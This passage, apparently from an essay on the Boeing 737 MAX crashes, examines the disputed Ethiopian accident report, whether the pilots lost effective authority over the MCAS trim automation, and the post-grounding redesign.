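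Ethiopia's final report was more controversial. *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), by the country's accident investigation bureau (EAIB), attributed the crash to repeated nose-down commands from MCAS that the crew could not recover from. The NTSB disputed that MCAS alone had made the aircraft unrecoverable. It pointed to the crew's response, their management of engine thrust and the airline's training, according to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*. The French investigation bureau (BEA), which had read the flight recorders for Ethiopia, had also asked for a fuller analysis of the crew's performance, according to AVweb's *French Investigators Join NTSB In Criticizing Ethiopian 737 Max Report*. When the EAIB left out their comments, both agencies published them. In January 2023 the NTSB (2023) released further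 objections to several findings that it had not had a chance to review.

The criticism about thrust is strong, because less thrust would have kept the speed down and reduced the load on the trim wheel. But all the parties had interests to protect. Ethiopian Airlines belongs to the Ethiopian state, and the NTSB represents the country that built and certified the aircraft. France had less at stake, although a French company helps make the engines. The BEA's agreement with the NTSB is therefore some evidence for the NTSB's view.

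One reply is that a designer should expect the kind of mistakes the crews made. The NTSB itself wrote in 2019 that experts generally want aircraft designed to limit the consequences of human error. A pilot with a shaking control column and a false airspeed reading may well leave the thrust high, since a stall warning is normally a reason to add power. Another reply is that if the airline had trained the crew badly, the fault lay at the blunt end.

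Neither reply shows that the crews' actions made no difference. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* criticizes the Ethiopian report for leaving potentially useful safety lessons unexplored. An investigator can ask why the thrust stayed high without implying that the pilots are to blame. KNKT states that its reports are not intended to imply blame or liability.

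### Was it a double bind?

The pilots were responsible for their flights and had the formal authority to switch off the trim, but this leaves open whether they also had effective authority. For a mode change, the test of effective authority was whether a pilot who understood the automation perfectly could have got the flight path she wanted in time.

Lion Air 610 easily passes this test, because an informed crew could have left the flaps out or moved the cutout switches at any point in the nine minutes after the first activation. The pilots lacked the knowledge to do this. Boeing had withheld part of it, false warnings from the broken sensor obscured more, and a perfunctory log entry from the previous flight left out the rest. The crew lost effective authority because they did not know how to use their formal authority. No rule or penalty kept them from using the switches, so this was not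 a double bind on the strict definition.

The Ethiopian flight comes closer to a double bind. Its crew knew to use the stabilizer trim cutout switches and did so, which stopped MCAS from moving the stabilizer but also disabled the electric trim they needed. Without it, they apparently could not move the stabilizer themselves. Turning the switches back on would let them trim quickly but would also bring back MCAS. The earlier 737 NG had separate cutout switches for the automatic trim and the pilots' electric trim, so a crew could stop one and keep the other. On the MAX, either switch disconnected both.

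Reviewers could also fault this crew whichever way they chose. The directive told them to leave the switches off, so turning the motor back on was an error. If they had obeyed and crashed while still pulling on the column, someone would have asked why they did not use the electric trim. An ideal crew would have escaped by trimming fully before using the switches or by reducing thrust early, but those solutions were available only in the first minute or so. Once the aircraft was fast, low and badly out of trim, the crew had few good options, and we do not know whether either pilot had time to think about blame.

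The MAX is therefore more accurately described as a case of lost effective authority, which became something like a double bind in the last minutes of the second flight. The stronger charge against Boeing is that it gave the pilots the safety function of correcting MCAS without telling them they had it.

### The redesign

Regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020. In a statement on the Indonesian report, Boeing listed the main changes to MCAS and promised new manuals and training. The FAA also required MAX pilots to train in a simulator.

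| Change | What it does | What it restores |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS operates only if both sensors agree | Stops one false reading from setting it off | Authority, by removing a false reason for the machine to act |
| MCAS activates only once per event | Ends the cycle of trim and renewed trim | Authority |
| Pilots can always overcome its trim with the column | Makes pulling back effective again | Authority |
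| The "AOA DISAGREE" message works on every aircraft | Tells the crew that a sensor may be wrong | Knowledge |
| Manuals describe MCAS, and pilots practice in a simulator | Lets crews recognize a failure and rehearse the response | Knowledge |

The column limit gives the pilots the most authority. It works even if they have misunderstood the problem, since they would pull back on the column anyway. In this respect it resembles the soft limits that Billings preferred. The two-sensor comparison prevents the failure from starting, but if the sensors disagree, MCAS is unavailable and the pilots have to fly without the help that Boeing added it to provide. That seems a good tradeoff, because MCAS matters only in unusual maneuvers.

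The changes that restore knowledge are probably less reliable, because a crew has to recall that knowledge under pressure. The emergency directive had given the Ethiopian pilots much of it, but their plane crashed anyway. Crews still need the knowledge, because if they know what MCAS does, they can at least guess when it is acting on bad data.

The MCAS redesign does not deal with competing alerts. A failed angle-of-attack sensor can still trigger the captain's stick shaker and make the captain's instruments disagree with the first officer's, and the crew still has to decide which checklist to run first.
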